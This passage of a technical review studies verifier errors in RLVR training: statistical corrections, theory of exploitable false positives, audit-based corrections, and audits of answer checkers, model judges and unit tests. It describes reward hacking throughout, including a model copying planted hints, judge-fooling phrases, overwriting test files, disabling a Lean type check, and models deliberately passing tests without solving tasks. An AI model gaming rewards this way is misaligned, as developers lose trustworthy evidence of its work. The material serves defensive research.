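The formula counts every accepted response as correct and every overturned rejection as a real false negative. False positives among the accepted responses make the estimate too low. Mistakes by the judge can make it far too high, especially on hard problems, where nearly all rejected responses are wrong. Suppose only 60 of 1,024 rollouts are correct and the checker accepts 48 of them, so the true rate is again 0.2. A judge that recognizes 90% of false negatives but also overturns 5% of correct rejections would lead to an estimate of about 59 false negatives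 instead of 12. The estimated rate would be 0.55, and the forward weights would be 0.55 and −0.45 instead of 0.2 and −0.8. The expected direction would be unchanged, but the baseline would be wrong.

The method does not estimate the false positive rate, because that would require trusted labels for accepted responses. When $\rho_0$ is unknown and the checker rarely accepts wrong answers, Cai and colleagues recommend the forward correction.

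### When errors depend on content

Even if errors are random within each prompt, their rates can differ between prompts. Each prompt then has its own $J$, and its gradient shrinks accordingly. El Mansouri and colleagues allow for this in their theory but use a single pair of rates in their experiments. A single pair cannot restore the balance between prompts or help where $J$ is negative, as it may be for a prompt with a wrong answer key. On a prompt with negative $J$, the policy unlearns the correct answer, even if the average $J$ over all prompts is well above zero.

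If errors depend on the response itself, the expected update is no longer proportional to the true gradient. Cai and colleagues split the expected update for correct or incorrect responses into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,g \mid r^*] = \mathbb{E}[w \mid r^*]\;\mathbb{E}[g \mid r^*] + \operatorname{Cov}(w, g \mid r^*)$$

The correction is designed for the first part. The second part, a covariance, is zero for random errors but nonzero if the verifier favors some feature that the policy can make more or less common in its responses.

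Suppose 10% of incorrect responses begin with a confident phrase. The verifier accepts 55% of those and 5% of the other incorrect responses. The average false positive rate is still 0.1, so with $\rho_1 = 0.2$ the backward correction uses the same two values as before, 1.29 and −0.14. Incorrect responses earn zero on average, as intended, but those with the phrase average 0.64 and the others average −0.07. If the policy solves the prompt a quarter of the time, its average corrected reward is 0.25. Incorrect responses with the phrase earn more than that, so training makes them more common. The false positive rate then rises above 0.1, and the correction no longer gives incorrect responses an average reward of zero.

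Re-estimating the rate would correct the average, but every accepted response would still get the same reward, with or without the phrase. When surface features predict both the verifier's decisions and what the policy writes, Cai and colleagues advise combining the correction with a more robust verifier or with separate reliability estimates for different responses.

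## Theory: errors a model can exploit, and what an outside check adds

The corrections in the previous section rely on errors being random. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze mistakes the verifier makes every time, which a policy can learn to exploit. They ask when training makes wrongly accepted responses more common, and whether a developer could notice or reverse the trend without an outside source of correct labels.

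### Correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses

Their verifier is a fixed, deterministic rule, and they assume that it never rejects a correct response. Every response therefore falls into one of three groups: correct ($G$), wrongly accepted ($H$, for "hack") or rejected ($N$). Training changes only the probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$ with which the policy produces each group, not which group a response belongs to.

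The average reward is the acceptance probability $p_A = p_G + p_H$. A policy with $p_G = 0.6$ and $p_H = 0.1$ earns 0.7, and so does one with the two numbers swapped. Write $h = p_H/p_A$ for the wrongly accepted share, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Since $p_G = p_A(1-h)$, correctness changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_G}{dt} = (1-h)\frac{dp_A}{dt} - p_A\frac{dh}{dt}$$

The first term is the gain from higher acceptance, and the second is the loss from a growing wrongly accepted share. Moya and colleagues model training as gradient flow, which follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, so acceptance never falls. Correctness falls whenever the loss exceeds the gain, but it can rise even as the wrongly accepted share grows. For example, if acceptance rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while $h$ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, correctness rises from 0.45 to 0.64.

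### What makes the wrongly accepted share grow

Let $\bar g_G$, $\bar g_H$ and $\bar g_N$ be the average of $g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over each group. Each is the direction in which the weights must move to make that group more likely. The odds that an accepted response is wrong then change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p_A(1-p_A)\Big[\underbrace{(\bar g_H - \bar g_G)\cdot(\bar g_G - \bar g_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{h\,\lVert \bar g_H - \bar g_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

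The wrongly accepted share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

Hack bias is never negative. Wrongly accepted responses contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share, so training promotes them more strongly when they are more common. Leakage can have either sign. It is positive when the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones favors wrongly accepted responses even more. For example, suppose many rejected responses omit the marked box for the answer, most correct responses include it, and wrongly accepted guesses always include it. Training the model to use the box then favors the guesses most.

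In the simplest case, one prompt has three possible responses, one from each group, and each response has its own adjustable score. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is $2h$, so the wrong response gains on the correct one only if it is already more common. A neural network shares its weights between responses, which can move this threshold anywhere.

Moya and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulated problem with known answers, where the threshold at the start of training works out at $h = 0.25$:

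| Wrongly accepted share at the start | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Falls |

Average reward rose in all three cases. They then kept the starting share at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness rose throughout with leakage of −3, but fell after a brief rise with leakage of +1. Both runs started with the same verifier error rate, so no one could have predicted the outcome from that rate alone.

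### Why the training record cannot expose the errors

The next question is whether a developer could find the wrong responses from the training record. Moya and colleagues define this record broadly, as every prompt, response and verdict, the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients, and anything a program could compute from them. It therefore includes the usual inputs to a statistical filter, such as the policy's confidence or the agreement between rollouts.

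Take the earlier group of eight rollouts, in which the verifier accepted three. Call them A, B and C, and consider two possible worlds:

| | A | B | C | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict in both worlds | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Truth in world 1 | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Truth in world 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

The rewards are the same in both worlds, so GRPO computes the same advantages and makes the same update. Given the same random draws, the updated policy produces the same next rollouts, which receive the same verdicts, so the two training runs stay identical. In general, if $c_1$ marks the correct responses in one world and $R$ is the verdict, then $c_2 = R - c_1$ describes a second world in which the correct and wrongly accepted responses are swapped. We cannot distinguish the two worlds with any amount of training data from the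 same verifier.

This means a program cannot be guaranteed to identify the wrong responses. A program that labels C as wrong is right in world 1 and mistaken in world 2. For any accepted response, the program's error probabilities in the two worlds add up to one, so it errs at least half the time in at least one world. Knowing that the verifier makes some mistakes would not help, because the verifier makes mistakes in both worlds.

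Even detecting that errors exist cannot be guaranteed. World 1 also produces the same record as a world in which A, B and C are all correct, so an alarm based on that record goes off equally often in both. If it catches 90% of faulty runs, it also raises a false alarm in 90% of the matching clean ones.

A developer might accept a weaker goal, which is to make wrong responses rarer without making correct ones rarer, and without knowing which responses are wrong. Moya and colleagues call this selective control. In world 1 it requires the probability of C to fall and the combined probability of A and B not to fall. In world 2 it requires the reverse. The update is the same in both worlds, so it cannot satisfy both requirements.

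Regularization, which discourages large or unstable changes to the policy, does not escape this limit. A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy near a reference model, and Moya and colleagues prove that, for a policy that starts at the reference, it also limits how far $p_H$ can move:

$$|p_H - p_{H,\text{ref}}| \le \sqrt{\frac{1 - p_A(0)}{2\beta}}$$

For a policy that starts with 50% acceptance, $\beta = 1$ limits the change to 50 percentage points. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value Cai and colleagues use, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it does not limit the change. The penalty also restricts good changes as much as bad ones.

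Moya and colleagues also tested a penalty on the size of the reward gradient and scored each run under two opposite assignments of correctness. Tuning the penalty only changed which assignment benefited. Without the penalty, every update was selective under the first assignment and none were under the second. With the strongest penalty, none were selective under the first and fewer than a quarter were under the second.

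### How far the result reaches

These worst-case results show that no method can succeed in every world that fits the record, but a method may still work well in the actual one. A developer who knows something about the errors can rule out some of those worlds.

Suppose that the eight rollouts are the policy's only responses, all equally likely, and that the developer knows the false positive rate is 1/6. In world 1 the verifier accepts one of six wrong responses, which matches this rate. In world 2 it accepts two of seven, which does not. The developer can therefore rule out the swap and conclude that exactly one accepted response is wrong, but it could be A, B or C. Selective control would have to lower the probability of each of these three responses without lowering the combined probability of the other two, which is impossible.

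If errors were random, as Cai and colleagues assume, repeated verdicts would gradually separate correct responses from wrong ones. Moya and colleagues analyze fixed mistakes, which violate this assumption because a response in $H$ passes every time.

A filter can also work without an outside check of the responses if the developer has outside information about what the verifier's errors look like. For example, if the developer has good reason to think that nearly all the false positives are very short responses, dropping short accepted responses will remove many of them. The same filter would do harm on a task where the best answers are short.

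### The same argument for corrupted rewards

A similar argument predates RLVR. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study an agent that moves between states and sees a possibly corrupted version of each state's true reward. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reading when it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its reward sensor.

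Regret is the true reward that an agent loses by not knowing which world it is in. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof constructs a mirror world for each world, in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent sees exactly the same rewards. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so any behavior that earns a high true reward in one earns a low true reward in the other. In the robot's case, it cannot tell whether the false reading comes from the shower or from baking cakes.

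Everitt and colleagues also show what extra information solves the problem. Suppose the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states, at most $m$ of which give corrupted information. It can then learn every true reward if each state is observable either from one state known to be safe or from more than $2m$ states. In the second case, a majority vote is always right because at most $m$ votes are wrong. In RLVR, the safe state resembles a trusted check, and the vote resembles a panel of judges. The panel's guarantee requires that at most $m$ judges be wrong, so it fails if a phrase misleads most of them.

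Their other remedy, quantilization, adds no information. The agent picks at random among many states with high observed rewards instead of going to the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret per step is at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. If up to 10% are corrupt, the bound rises to 0.53. The proof assumes that truly good states are plentiful, which poorly describes a hard problem that the policy rarely solves.

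### Correcting training with audits

In RLVR, the most direct outside information is an audit, a trusted label that says whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate $\nabla p_H$, the direction that makes wrongly accepted responses more likely, and then move the weights the opposite way. On its own, this step could also reduce acceptance, so they first remove the part of $\nabla p_H$ that lies along the reward gradient $\nabla p_A$. They call the result the projected audit correction:

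$$u = -\lambda\left(\nabla p_H - \frac{\nabla p_H\cdot\nabla p_A}{\lVert\nabla p_A\rVert^2}\,\nabla p_A\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Because $u$ is orthogonal to $\nabla p_A$, it does not change how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Any probability it takes from wrongly accepted responses must therefore go to correct ones.

The case with three responses shows the difference. If each has probability 1/3, the two versions change their scores as follows, for $\lambda = 1$:

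| | Correct | Wrongly accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without projection | +1/9 | −2/9 | +1/9 |
| With projection | +1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |

Without projection, the correction promotes the rejected response as much as the correct one. The correction must also outweigh the verifier's push toward the wrong response. In this example, $p_H$ falls only if $\lambda$ is greater than 2/3.

The theorem behind the method assumes that audits cover all the wrongly accepted responses the policy produces. If the correction also stays strong enough throughout training, the share of wrongly accepted responses falls exponentially toward a ceiling set by the verifier's remaining push toward them. Doubling $\lambda$ halves that ceiling.

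Auditing every accepted response takes a lot of work, but a random sample can replace it. If the developer audits each accepted response with probability $s$ and weights each error found by $1/s$, the estimate of $\nabla p_H$ is right on average. The same weighting gives a corrected reward. An accepted response earns 1 unless an audit finds it wrong, in which case it earns $1 - 1/s$. With $s = 1/4$, a wrongly accepted response earns 1 three times in four and −3 otherwise, which averages to zero.

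Unlike the backward correction, this audit-based correction also works for systematic errors, because the developer randomly chooses which responses to audit. Every accepted response must have some chance of an audit, and fewer audits make the reward noisier. If each accepted response is audited with probability $s$, the reward of a wrongly accepted response has variance $(1-s)/s$, which is 3 when $s$ is 25% and 19 when $s$ is 5%.

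### The language-model experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gives six digits and a table for replacing each one with two digits, so the correct answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right but whose first ten contain at least one mistake, so copying the hint earns full reward for a wrong answer.

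Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, each with two prompts and eight responses per prompt. The table gives results on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Plain GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
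| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, one quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection, one quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

The model learned to copy the hint under plain GRPO. One-quarter auditing prevented this with an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for full auditing.

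The audits mattered much more than the projection. Projection sped up learning with full auditing, where correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with it and 65.6% without it. By the end, the version without projection was slightly ahead, though the difference was within the variation between runs. Moya and colleagues did not compare either version with a simpler veto, which would set the reward of each response that an audit found wrong to zero. With full auditing and no false negatives, that veto would give exactly the oracle reward.

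The task is artificial in ways that make the model more likely to exploit the reward and the audits more likely to correct it. Every prompt contained the exploit, the model had already learned to use it, and the audit labels were perfect. There was also only one main exploit to suppress, so a few dozen labels could reveal it. A policy that finds many rare exploits might need far more audits.

The correction's guarantee also depends on the assumption of no false negatives. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, training can make those responses rarer, so total correctness can fall even while wrongly accepted responses decline. The limits on what can be learned from the record hold without this assumption, since allowing more kinds of error only adds possible worlds.

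### Combining two imperfect checks

Perfect labels are rarely available for every response, so most gates use a second automatic check that also makes mistakes. A gate that requires both checks to pass is itself a fixed verifier, so the limits above still apply to wrong responses that pass both. The fewer of these there are, the more the gate helps.

The earlier formulas for vetoes and appeals give the combined error rates. If the two checks' errors are independent, the second check's rates, $\rho_0'$ and $\rho_1'$, replace $a$ and $1-b$. Requiring both checks to accept then multiplies their false positive rates but raises the false negative rate, because either check can reject a correct answer. Accepting an answer that passes either check multiplies the false negative rates and raises the false positive rate.

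For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi cite rates measured by Cai and colleagues for a rule-based checker and a model judge. Combining them gives:

| Reward requires | False positives | False negatives | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule to accept | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Judge to accept | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Both to accept | 0% | 24.9% | 0.75 |
| Either to accept | 33.6% | 1.7% | 0.65 |

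The rule alone has the highest $J$. Using the judge as a veto removes no false positives, because the rule has none, and rejects another 14.5% of correct responses. Using it as an appeal recovers 8.7% of correct responses but accepts 33.6% of wrong ones.

This ranking holds whether or not the two checks' errors are independent. The rule makes no false positives, so the only uncertainty is how much the two checks' false negatives overlap. Depending on that overlap, $J$ is between 0.73 and 0.84 when both checks must accept, and between 0.56 and 0.66 when either is enough.

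In general, with independent errors, a veto raises $J$ only if

$$\rho_0(1-\rho_0') > (1-\rho_1)\rho_1'$$

The left side is the share of wrong responses that the veto newly rejects, and the right side is the share of correct responses that it newly rejects. An appeal raises $J$ only if $\rho_1(1-\rho_1') > (1-\rho_0)\rho_0'$. For the rule on MATH-500, a judge with the same false negative rate would need a false positive rate below 8.7% to be worth adding as an appeal. The decision also depends on which check is already in use. A developer who already uses the judge would raise $J$ from 0.50 to 0.75 by adding the rule as a veto.

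### How shared errors weaken a gate

Two checks that make the same mistakes provide less protection than the multiplication suggests. If $\phi$ is the correlation between their false positives, and both have rate $\rho_0$, the chance that both accept a wrong response is

$$\rho_0^2 + \phi\,\rho_0(1-\rho_0)$$

An example gate has two judges, each with the MATH-500 rates. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 between judges on a different task, and this example uses that value for both kinds of error.

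| Correlation | False positives | False negatives | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3% | 29.8% | 0.59 |
| 0.39 | 20.0% | 24.5% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

A correlation of 0.39 nearly doubles the false positives but barely changes $J$, because the judges also agree more often on correct responses. Using a different model as the second judge may not prevent this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that shared errors persisted across changes in model family, prompt style and training seed.

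Errors can also be correlated between rollouts. For example, a wrong reference answer can make a checker misjudge every response to a prompt in the same way. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) argues that adding verifiers to a majority vote does not reduce this correlation. That is true if all the verifiers use the same wrong reference, but a check that does not depend on the reference could still help.

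An average correlation can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that 10% of wrong responses open with a phrase that both judges always accept, and that the judges err independently on the rest. If each judge still has a false positive rate of 33.6%, the correlation is only 0.22, and the gate accepts 16% of wrong responses. Once the policy learns to use the phrase every time, the gate accepts every wrong response.

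Now suppose only the first judge has this weakness. The gate then starts out accepting 11% of wrong responses, which is only slightly better. But a wrong response with the phrase passes only a third of the time, compared with at least 70% for a correct one, so solving the problem earns more reward on average than using the phrase. On hard prompts, a one-in-three chance of passing can still exceed the policy's average reward, so the phrase can spread for a while.

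*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) finds that averages can also understate the value of a check that draws on a different source of evidence and helps on only a small set of cases.

### When J and resistance to exploitation disagree

$J$ describes the responses the policy produces now, but resistance to exploitation depends on what the policy could learn to produce. The design with the best $J$ may therefore not be the most resistant to exploitation.

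Suppose that unit tests reject 5% of correct programs and accept 2% of incorrect ones, and that the incorrect programs that pass all do so by overwriting the test file. The tests' $J$ is 0.93. A developer could add a second check that rejects every program that touches the file, but also rejects 15% of correct programs. This lowers $J$ to 0.81, so a comparison based on $J$ favors the tests alone. But if the policy learns to overwrite the file every time, the tests accept everything and their $J$ drops to 0, while $J$ with the second check stays at 0.81.

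Appeals carry the opposite risk. If the extra false positives in the earlier appeal example came from a phrase the policy can learn, the appeal could eventually accept every wrong response. The strict checker would then be the better choice, despite its lower initial $J$.

A measured false positive rate of zero means only that the sampled responses contained no successful exploit. To compare two designs, a developer also needs to know how often each accepts wrong responses that contain a particular trigger, and how easily the policy can produce that trigger.

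## Audits: what errors real verifiers make

An audit runs a verifier on a fixed set of responses and compares its verdicts with a more trusted judgment, which may come from people, a stronger model or extra tests. The choice of trusted judgment can affect the measured error rate as much as the verifier does. Audits also report different quantities. The false negative rate $\rho_1$ is the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects, but many papers give the share of rejections that are wrong, or the share of tasks on which some error is possible.

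### Answer checkers

Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three popular checkers on responses from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o decided whether each answer matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples. At least 98% of the responses that the checkers accepted were correct. The share of correct responses that they accepted varied much more:

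| Checker | MATH (competition problems) | Skywork-OR1 (harder math) | WebInstruct-Verified (physics, finance and other subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 88% | 47% |

A checker's precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a checker accepts 88% of correct responses and 2.5% of incorrect ones. Its precision is 99% when the model is right 70% of the time, but only 65% on prompts the model solves 5% of the time. High precision on a strong model's outputs is therefore weak evidence of high precision on hard prompts.

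The most quoted figure on false negatives comes from Xu and colleagues. They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 math problems and kept the 226,000 that contained a marked final answer but failed a rule-based checker. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and a manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, though Cai and colleagues cite it as a false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that are rejected. If nearly all of the roughly one million responses had a marked answer and the accepted ones were correct, the false negative rate would be about 10%. Unmarked responses would make it somewhat higher.

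Most of these errors came from ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection is certainly an error and no trusted judge is needed. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were settings of the same library but disagreed on half of the pairs. In one of these settings, a period after the answer was enough to turn an acceptance into a rejection.

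Changes to whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under that library's default setting. But these changes also made up half of the trials, and the checker rejected them at the same rate as rewritten sets (37%). Real responses contain a different mix, so the audit is more useful for finding faults than for estimating how often they occur in training.

Xin also found a systematic false positive. One checker allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. Averaging over all the off-by-one tests makes this look like a 16% error rate.

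### Wrong references and wrong formal statements

Wrong references are common even in widely used datasets. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgments on mathematical reasoning steps. They also describe an experiment that used a model's apparently wrong answers as deliberately false labels. About 16% of those answers were correct but had been marked wrong because the original references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

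In formal mathematics, the theorem statement serves as the reference. Gupta and Joshi summarize an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof of the fault. Some statements were vacuous, so a verifier would reward proofs that showed nothing about the intended problem. Others were impossible to prove, so it would reject every attempt. A system that translated answers into Lean before proving them reached a precision of only 84.5%, even though Lean itself is far more reliable.

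The developer must also protect the proof checker from the policy. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found a task whose grader accepted a Lean proof from a submission that had disabled the kernel's type check.

### Unit tests

Short programming exercises usually come with few tests, so false positives are the main problem. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered measured success rates by up to 19–29%.

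Larger test suites can also give wrong verdicts. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, and an extended version has about 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined all 2,821 cases from one model's training in which a program passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Only 48% were verifiably wrong code. Many of the remaining cases reflected quirks of the extended tests, so an audit that counted every failure as a false positive could have reported double the true rate. For two other models, the share of verifiably wrong code was 45% and 63%.

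Tests for larger software tasks can reject correct fixes and accept faulty ones. In SWE-bench and similar collections, an agent must fix a reported problem in a code repository, and hidden tests taken from the developers' own fix determine whether it succeeded. Because the developers wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix, the tests may require details missing from the problem description, and they may miss damage that only a different fix would cause. In an example from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), the task is to stop a date widget from crashing on very large numbers, but the test passes only if the widget returns one exact string that is not in the description.

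*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks. Two language models looked for unfair requirements in the tests and wrote alternative fixes that violated them. In 55% of 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected an alternative that at least one of the models judged reasonable. The audit also counted 26% of 1,854 passing patches (proposed code changes) as wrong because both models judged them incorrect and a script exposed broken behavior. Two human reviewers checked 15 of those patches and judged 10 and 12 of them wrong, respectively, so the true share may be lower. The first percentage is a share of tasks and the second is a share of patches, and a task with an unfair test may still accept many correct fixes.

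In a sample of 512 tasks, unfair tests were most common among those that a small model failed in all eight attempts, affecting 74% of them, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A filter on success rates cannot separate tasks with unfair tests from tasks that are merely hard. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 77 never-solved tasks with ones the model sometimes solved, they discarded 20 sound tasks, and 97 tasks in the new set still had unfair tests.

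Human screening has not removed all unfair tests. Annotators screened the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for them, yet Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of the tasks using a pair of model judges. On tasks already labeled fair or unfair, the pair had caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. After a model loosened the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because forced loosening of tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged also let 29% of failing patches pass.

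Estimates of false positives vary even more across three audits of SWE-bench Verified and the newer benchmark DeepSWE. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the existing tests, *TestJack* (2026) wrote new tests for each passing patch, and Rajan compared each patch's behavior with that of the reference fix.

| Audit | Passing patches | Evidence that a patch is wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 on SWE-bench Verified | Fails strengthened tests | 19.8% |
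| *TestJack* | 805 on SWE-bench Verified | Fails a new test that the reference fix passes | 7.6% |
| *TestJack* | Passing runs on DeepSWE | Fails a new test that the reference fix passes | 43.5% |
| Rajan | 1,344 on DeepSWE | Differs from the reference on a stated requirement, and three model reviews call it wrong | 0.9% |

The models and patches differ between audits, but much of the gap on DeepSWE probably comes from different standards of evidence. A new test can be unfair in the same way as an old one, even if the reference fix passes it. Rajan's rule avoids many such cases but misses wrong patches that its few probes do not expose.

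All of these patches came from agents trying to solve the task. Rajan also asked models to pass the tests without solving the task, and counted a success when a patch passed but behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, so the measured weakness of the tests more than doubled with a better attacker. Both models saw part of the reference fix, and without it the newer model's rate fell to 32%. Some of the differences in behavior may be harmless, since only 21.8% of tasks showed one on an input that the problem description mentions.

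### Checks written by models

A developer who finds weak tests might ask a language model to write stronger ones, but these tend to err in the other direction, by rejecting correct code. Of 105 model-written tests that Rajan could run on the reference fix, 61.9% rejected it. The causes included wrong import paths and an assertion that reversed a function's documented behavior. A model judge was little help in choosing among the tests. It was right in only 31 of the 61 cases where it decided that a test would block a known exploit and running the test could confirm this or rule it out. Discarding every test that fails on the reference fix is an easy way to remove the worst of these errors, but some of the remaining tests accepted the exploit as well as the fix.

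Model-written checks can be accurate when the property is easy to compute. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model wrote a separate program for each theorem to test proposed counterexamples. An author with graduate training in the subject reviewed 177 verdicts and disagreed with 2 of 101 acceptances and 2 of 76 rejections. These programs can directly test the conditions that define a counterexample, whereas the writer of a test for a software fix has to guess which of many possible behaviors the problem description allows.

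### Model judges

Model judges more often err by accepting wrong solutions than by rejecting correct ones. The judge in the earlier MATH-500 example is typical. Gupta and Joshi cite an exception, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which had a false positive rate of 2.0% and a false negative rate of 39.2%. The wrong solutions used to measure these rates were deliberately corrupted versions of correct ones, which may be easier to reject than a policy's natural mistakes.

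The accuracy of an appeal should be measured on responses the first checker has rejected, because these are harder to judge than average. *From Accuracy to Robustness* measured this for the Hugging Face checker's rejections. A general model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 68% of the time when it overturned a rejection, and it found 49% of the false negatives. A model of the same size trained for verification was right 90% of the time and found 86% of the false negatives.

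Few responses reach the appeal to the general model, so its errors have little effect on aggregate precision. On one dataset, adding the model raised the share of correct responses accepted from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. Wrong responses therefore rose from 0.5% to 1.4% of all rewarded responses, and the new errors came from a judge that a policy might learn to fool.

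Judges can respond to surface features unrelated to correctness. *From Accuracy to Robustness* gave 16 judge models answers that contained no solution, in 13 patterns. The most effective pattern fooled one small math model 78% of the time. Training a judge for verification did not reliably help. It made one judge more accurate on ordinary responses but raised its failure rate on one pattern from 22% to 35%. Two judges that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in any of six representative patterns.

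A verifier that rarely fails on one list of tricks may still fail often on another. Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of 1.2% of the answers in that test, but Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which its average false positive rate was 66.8% on a different set of trivial inputs.

### Errors that occur together

If any two of $n$ verdicts have error correlation $\phi$, together they carry about as much information as

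$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\phi}$$

independent ones. Kohli's panel of nine judges, with an average correlation of 0.39, comes to 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* applied the formula to 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from a small model. The overall correlation was 0.53, so the eight rollouts in a group were equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs and 0.69 for those with square roots. However, the calculation used the checkers' verdicts instead of human labels, so it mixes verifier errors with prompt difficulty. A problem the model always gets wrong would raise the correlation even if the checker were perfect.

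Xu and colleagues found better evidence of whole-group errors by having language models relabel the rollouts from their training runs. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct rollout for 50% of prompts, while the relabeling found none for only 35%. The checker had therefore rejected every correct rollout for 15% of prompts, which left GRPO with no signal on them. A filter that looks for disagreement within a group can't detect these errors, because every rollout in the group received the same reward, but an appeal could recover the missing rewards.

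### Error rates that change with the generator

*From Accuracy to Robustness* found that the Hugging Face checker accepted an average of 92% of correct responses from two reasoning models, and a larger share from weaker models. Stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers, which they may write in forms that a checker does not recognize.

Judges that work without a reference answer can deteriorate far more. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 32% of wrong responses from a weak generator and 83% from a strong one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more convincing. It also rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A statistical correction that assumes fixed false positive and false negative rates would miss both of these variations.

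These comparisons use different models, and a single policy may change differently as it trains. Gupta and Joshi treat drift during training as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer. Cai and colleagues' running estimate could track a change in false negatives but not in false positives.

### What fixed outputs leave out

An audit on fixed outputs can predict verifier errors during training well when the policy keeps making the mistakes that the audit measured. Before training on MBPP, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per task and recorded how often they passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of false positives later rewarded on each task during training, but it did not predict how those errors affected the final model.

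The prediction is much less reliable when the policy can discover new responses. The judge that became more accurate after training for verification later gave rewards that diverged from the oracle reward. The untrained version's rewards did not diverge in the same setting, although it too accepted more than 20% of the answers in several of the meaningless patterns. *From Accuracy to Robustness* suggests that the policy was too weak to find the untrained judge's flaws. If so, that judge could fail with a stronger policy.

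Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and testing model judges separately with adversarial inputs. They found no study that directly measured how often policies produce exploitable false positives during training and compared that rate with what static audits predict.

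## Experiments with randomly corrupted rewards

To test the theory of random errors, researchers choose a task where automatic checking is nearly perfect, flip the verdicts with a known probability during training, and score the trained model with the uncorrupted checker. Reported drops in performance range from almost nothing to more than 25 points. Much of the difference comes from which verdicts flip together and from details of the training setup.

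### Positive, zero and negative J

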